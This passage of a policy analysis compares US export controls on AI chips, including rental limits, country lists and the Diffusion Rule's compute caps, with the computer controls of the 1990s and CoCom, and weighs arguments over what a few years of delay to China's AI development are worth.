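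The November 2026 rule restricts renting chips over a network. The 1990s had nothing like today's market in rented computing power. A rented chip is easier to take back than a smuggled one, because the owner can end the service at any time. A gap remains, because Chinese companies may legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad, as Nanos and colleagues note.

Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, estimates how much these channels matter by comparing the computing power installed in the United States with the total available to Chinese firms. If the government strictly enforced its controls on smuggling and remote access and withdrew the licences for H200s, the American advantage in 2027 would be twelvefold instead of sixfold. Chinese firms would have about half the computing power they would otherwise have. On this estimate, the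 controls have some effect but fall well short of their full effect, and the leaks come mostly from weak enforcement and incomplete coverage rather than an outdated limit.

### Country lists and caps

Between 1999 and 2002 the US government moved countries only to less restricted computer tiers. Country lists for AI chips would loosen in the same way if pressure from companies and allies outweighed the fear of diversion. Since 2022, however, officials have both tightened and loosened these lists. They added countries in 2023 and January 2025, dropped the worldwide version in May 2025, and added countries again in November 2026.

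Lind and Mastanduno would expect the lists to grow. They found that CoCom began with a narrow set of military goods and widened it because Soviet civilian and military industry overlapped, Washington also used the controls to punish Soviet behaviour, and American politicians competed to be tough. After the invasion of Afghanistan, the United States pressed its allies to restrict even common personal computers. These wider controls caused resentment among the allies. The computer tiers of the 1990s loosened when Washington had no comparable rival. It now has one, so CoCom is probably a better guide than those tiers to how the country lists will change and how allies will react.

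The government never enforced the three-group AI Diffusion Rule, so predictions about its effects remain untested. Brookings' *The new AI diffusion export control rule will undermine US AI leadership* (2025) predicted that countries such as Brazil, India, Israel and the United Arab Emirates would respond by developing supplies independent of the United States and building closer technology ties with China. The rule's supporters expected it to keep the largest data centres under friendly control.

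The rule's caps on total quantity can still be compared with later data centres. Faster chips do not defeat a cap in TPP, but a fixed cap shrinks in relation to what developers need. In the ChinaTalk discussion, Heim compared the cap of about 50,000 H100s per country with a cluster of 100,000 that Elon Musk had recently announced. The cap was half as large. By November 2026 Colossus 2 had about 14 times the capacity of Horinger:

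81,000 × 14 ≈ 1.1 million H100s

50,000 / 1,100,000 ≈ 4.5 percent

In less than two years, a country's three-year allowance would have fallen from half the capacity of the largest data centre to less than a twentieth. The computer limits of the 1990s let through more over time, whereas this cap would have become stricter. Officials would probably have faced the same demands for regular increases. The limit of 12 million TPP on rentals to Chinese companies, in force since November 2026, can go out of date in the same way.

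### What a delay is worth

The best case for the AI chip rules holds even if they work only for a few years. Rhodium Group describes a debate over recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build the next generation of AI. Anthropic and many supporters of strict controls believe that a country with more computing power could soon turn a lead of months into a decisive one. They also argue that the United States can risk slowing its own development for safety only if China does too. If they are right, a control that delays China for three years and then becomes obsolete has served its purpose.

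Jensen Huang of Nvidia and others see this kind of self-improvement as another step in ordinary progress. If they are right, a lead of some months is worth much less, and the lost sales and a more self-reliant China matter more. We can't tell from the computer controls which view is right, because few of the weapons problems of the 1990s gave such an advantage to whoever solved them first.

Huang's side also argues that selling chips would keep China dependent on American technology. The prediction in Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* that Chinese developers will prefer Western chips whenever they can get them gives this some support. But the Chinese government may not let developers buy them. Lohn (2026) testified in April that China had not yet bought any of the newly permitted American chips and had apparently accepted shortages to promote its own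 industry. Analysts cited in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* expect Nvidia's share of the Chinese market to fall from 66 percent in 2024 to about 8 percent because of American restrictions and Chinese pressure to buy domestic chips.
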